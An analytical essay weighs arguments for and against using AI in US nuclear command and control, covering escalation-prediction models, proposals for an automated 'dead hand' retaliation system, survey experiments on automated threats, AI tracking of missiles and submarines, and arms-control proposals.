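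STRATCOM argues that AI strengthens deterrence by making the United States faster than an opponent. General Cotton said in October 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", in remarks quoted by the Arms Control Association. An adversary that doubts it can catch the United States off guard has less reason to attack. But the same advantage could make deterrence less stable. If Russian officers believed that American commanders could plan and order a strike before Moscow understood what was happening, they might want to fire sooner.

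In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) proposes leaving the decision to people but using AI to predict how an adversary would react. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, imagines a model that contains profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims and the forces on each side. Planners might ask it how China would respond to a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island. In Peters's example, the model gives a 68% chance that China would attack US bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

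That adds up to a 12% chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, and a president would badly want to know whether the true figure was 1% or 40%. No past cases exist to check the estimate against. Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they "can predict that better than humans can", but nobody has shown that they can. Researchers could partly test this by comparing how well models and experienced analysts forecast governments' responses to sanctions, exercises and conventional strikes. Good results would be encouraging, though they might not carry over to a nuclear crisis.

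RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a more modest use, in which a researcher runs a language model through hundreds of simulated crises, including a US–China conflict over Taiwan, to see how escalation builds up or stops. "The goal is not prediction," the researcher writes. This use is easier to defend because a planner who notices that escalation often follows one kind of attack can investigate why without trusting any percentage from the simulations.

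Two other points favour AI. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that AI support should be compared with what presidents have now, which is a few rushed minutes on a conference call. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks AI could strengthen human control in some settings, and stresses how much nuclear states care about controlling access to their weapons. Software that detected intruders at a storage site, for example, would help control access with no obvious effect on anyone's incentive to strike first.

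### The American "dead hand"

Some supporters would go much further and automate retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons would soon leave a president too little time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, pick the appropriate response and direct the forces.

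Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces more likely to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had just as little time to respond and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three, and wrote that getting people to face the problem mattered more to them than which solution was chosen.

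The name comes from a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which a former commander of Russia's missile forces says still works. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Soviet leaders had to activate Perimeter, which then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost communication with the leadership, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

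Perimeter reacted to an explosion that had already happened and, on this account, left the last step to a person. The American version would react to a warning before anything had exploded, which would make it faster but also expose it to the kinds of false alarms NORAD has had.

Critics responded quickly. In *Strangelove redux*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described the idea as giving AI control of the launch button. O'Brien disputed the premise that warning time was shrinking. Over a long distance, Russia's new glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives more warning. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon can't reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real threat, but the United States has faced that threat for decades.

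O'Brien also doubted that software could handle a war. A program that plays the board game Go always has accurate data on where the pieces are, whereas in a nuclear crisis an adversary would feed false data to some sensors and destroy others. There are cheaper fixes, such as more mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in the air. Submarines could also carry sealed instructions, as British ones do, to follow if the government is destroyed.

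O'Brien's argument is stronger because faster decisions help only if an attack is detected. The hardest case for Lowther and McGiffin is a stealthy cruise missile that nobody detects, and an AI that waits for a warning would not receive one either.

Lowther and McGiffin revised the plan in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). Soon after an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data and show the president the response chosen earlier for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, which a president could switch on during a crisis, the system would match the attack to one of the chosen responses and authorise the launch. The president would tell the adversary that the system was on.

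The revision would require several algorithms of different designs to agree before an assessment moved forward, and a person would step in if they didn't. This safeguard would help against a flaw in one algorithm, but not against false data that reached all of them. If serious false alarms came as often as in 1979–80, when NORAD had three in seven months, a 30-day crisis would have about a 35% chance of bringing at least one. That was an unusually bad period, and a system that checked the sensors directly might have rejected all three alarms. In automatic mode, the system would have to reject such alarms itself, because no officer would be there to phone the radar sites.

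The best part of the revised plan is working through scenarios in peacetime, which needs no AI. This would help because, according to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents don't take part in the military's nuclear exercises, so a president would face this decision without having practised it. No US official appears to have endorsed the automatic mode, which would break the 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop.

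### Would anyone believe an automatic threat?

A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz suspected that an automated launch system would make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way, and tested the idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

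In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin remains in charge of the decision, while in the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

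| Experiment | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% either way | 9 points lower with automation |

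The second experiment used milder wording that left out the sentence saying a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Because there were so few members of Parliament, each read both versions, in random order.

Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the politicians, who nevertheless became less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. Either is possible, but the nine-point drop in willingness represents about ten people, and reading both versions may have prompted the politicians to give different answers. The short account in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in August 2026, says the automated threats were more credible and more effective, although the politicians did not find them more credible.

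The scenario also removes the main reason to doubt the threat. A real government would have to work out whether the system existed and was switched on, and whether Putin had kept a way to stop it. In the first experiment, 42–47% of people still favoured defying the threat even though intelligence agencies vouched for it.

These results give Lowther and McGiffin a little support, since an American automatic mode might also frighten an attacker. But the experiment tested an invader's threat, and a tool that helps aggressors as much as defenders does not make deterrence more stable. People in both public samples also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that countries should not build such systems but should prepare for rivals who might.

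### What happens if AI can find the missiles

A counterforce strike on mobile launchers depends on finding them. As in the earlier example, a launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres by the time a missile arrives. Suppose a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres. An attacker would need at least 44 warheads to cover the whole area, or about 2,200 for 50 launchers, which is more than the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy.

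If AI tracked each launcher to within 5 kilometres, three warheads would be enough for each one, or 150 in all, and a previously impossible attack would become feasible. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and deterrence, told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in March 2026 that AI might shrink the search area by orders of magnitude.

An attacker still has to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and failures are independent, its chance of destroying all 50 is only 8%. That rises to about 61% if the chance for each launcher is 99%, and reaches 95% only if it is 99.9%. The attacker would also have to find the submarines at the same time, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

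Submarines are much harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, and the noise of waves and shipping drowns out the sounds that travel far. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine data from sonar, sensors that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and satellites that look for faint wakes, but covering an ocean would take an enormous number of sensors, some of them in hostile waters.

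Hiding launchers and submarines is also cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, move its launchers at night or under cloud, and build decoys. Adding 200 convincing decoys to the 50 launchers would raise the number of warheads the attacker needs from 150 to 750. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites a paper in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

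Others are less confident. In 2018 two researchers at RAND, a US research institute, suggested that AI could undermine mutual assured destruction by 2040. The Trumpet's *AI and the End of 'Mutually Assured Destruction'* later repeated the claim for a general audience. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that AI-assisted research will change the balance by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast AI progress could upset their conclusion, because countermeasures work only if the other side has time to build them. This is the weakest point in the reassuring view, because although netting takes only weeks, a quieter submarine takes many years.

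Even then, an attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A sensible president would not, and in this case distrust of AI makes an attack less likely.

### How a frightened owner might react

A country doesn't know how well an attacker's AI can track its missiles, so it may react to a capability that doesn't exist. Shanahan warns that the mere perception that a country is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, and the perception that it is using AI to track missiles could be too. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both the United States and China as opaque about AI in NC3, which leaves each to guess about the other.

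A country with mobile missiles could send more launchers out of their garages, which would protect them but, in a crisis, look like preparation for an attack. It could let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, which would make killing its leaders less useful but an unauthorised launch more likely. It could plan to fire as soon as its satellites report an attack, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous. Or it could build more missiles. All four responses would make the United States less safe, even if no American president ever intended to strike first.

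There is little evidence that this is already happening. China has about 600 warheads and may have 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, but there are several possible reasons for that growth, and they don't attribute it to AI. Russia's new weapons are a better precedent, though AI was not the cause. O'Brien explains them as a response to a long-standing Russian fear that precise American conventional weapons would destroy most of Russia's missiles and that missile defences would stop the rest. No public evidence ties a change in Russian or Chinese launch procedures to AI tracking.

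Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles would threaten Russian and Chinese forces more than American ones. US submarines have direct access to two oceans, while Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps where the US Navy could often follow them. The United States also has no mobile land-based missiles. This advantage may tempt the Pentagon to pursue better tracking. The danger to Americans would come mainly from how Russia and China responded.

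### The case for restraint

Arms control analysts think these pressures would add up. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) expects AI to shorten the time for judgement and give commanders menus of options that omit creative ways to end a crisis. Autonomous weapons might also attack targets linked to an opponent's nuclear forces and provoke retaliation. Kimball says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan but gives no details.

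Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. In a July 2026 speech, Kimball proposed that they keep AI that assists with warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and that they not use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans. The physical gap would rule out Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, but a false warning could still reach a president who then ordered a launch.

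Kimball's proposal to give up prompt retaliation would do more about that, because it would give the president time to discover the mistake. AI weakens the case for keeping a prompt-launch option if it produces more false alarms, but strengthens that case if it makes silos and command posts more vulnerable.

Scharre and Depp are somewhere between the two camps. In 2024 they argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks, and they wanted nuclear-armed states to commit to human control. Their June 2026 update, which is mostly about what governments had done since then, reported "modest progress" towards that goal, above all China's 2024 statement with the United States, which they called a valuable first step. They also mentioned continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

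Russia had made no such pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz wrote their study, but in May 2026 it said in a report to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. That wording would allow Perimeter, since leaders activate it and an officer takes part.

In its report to the same conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. The report is better evidence that the Trump administration had kept the full 2022 rule than STRATCOM's 2026 testimony is, but the report probably predates the June memorandum that revoked Biden's framework.

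### What would settle the argument

The two sides disagree about facts as well as values, and some of the facts are open to testing.

| Question | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI give leaders more time? | In exercises, teams with AI spend the saved minutes checking the warning | They decide sooner or ask for more options |
| Can models predict escalation? | They beat experienced analysts at forecasting real crises | Their percentages prove wrong or change with the wording |
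| Would automatic retaliation deter an attack? | Officials who doubt that the system is on still back down | They call the bluff or want a system of their own |
| Can missiles and submarines stay hidden? | Decoys and netting keep defeating the newest trackers | A tracker repeatedly finds almost all of them |
| How do rivals respond to better tracking? | They buy decoys and quieter submarines | They delegate launch authority or plan to fire on warning |

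The Pentagon could test on its own whether missile launchers and submarines can stay hidden from AI. One team could hide mock launchers and decoys across a large training range while another searched for them with the best available AI, and the Navy could run a similar test with its own submarines. The results would almost certainly be secret. If the hiding teams won, that secrecy would be unfortunate, because Russia and China would have as much reason as the United States to find the results reassuring.
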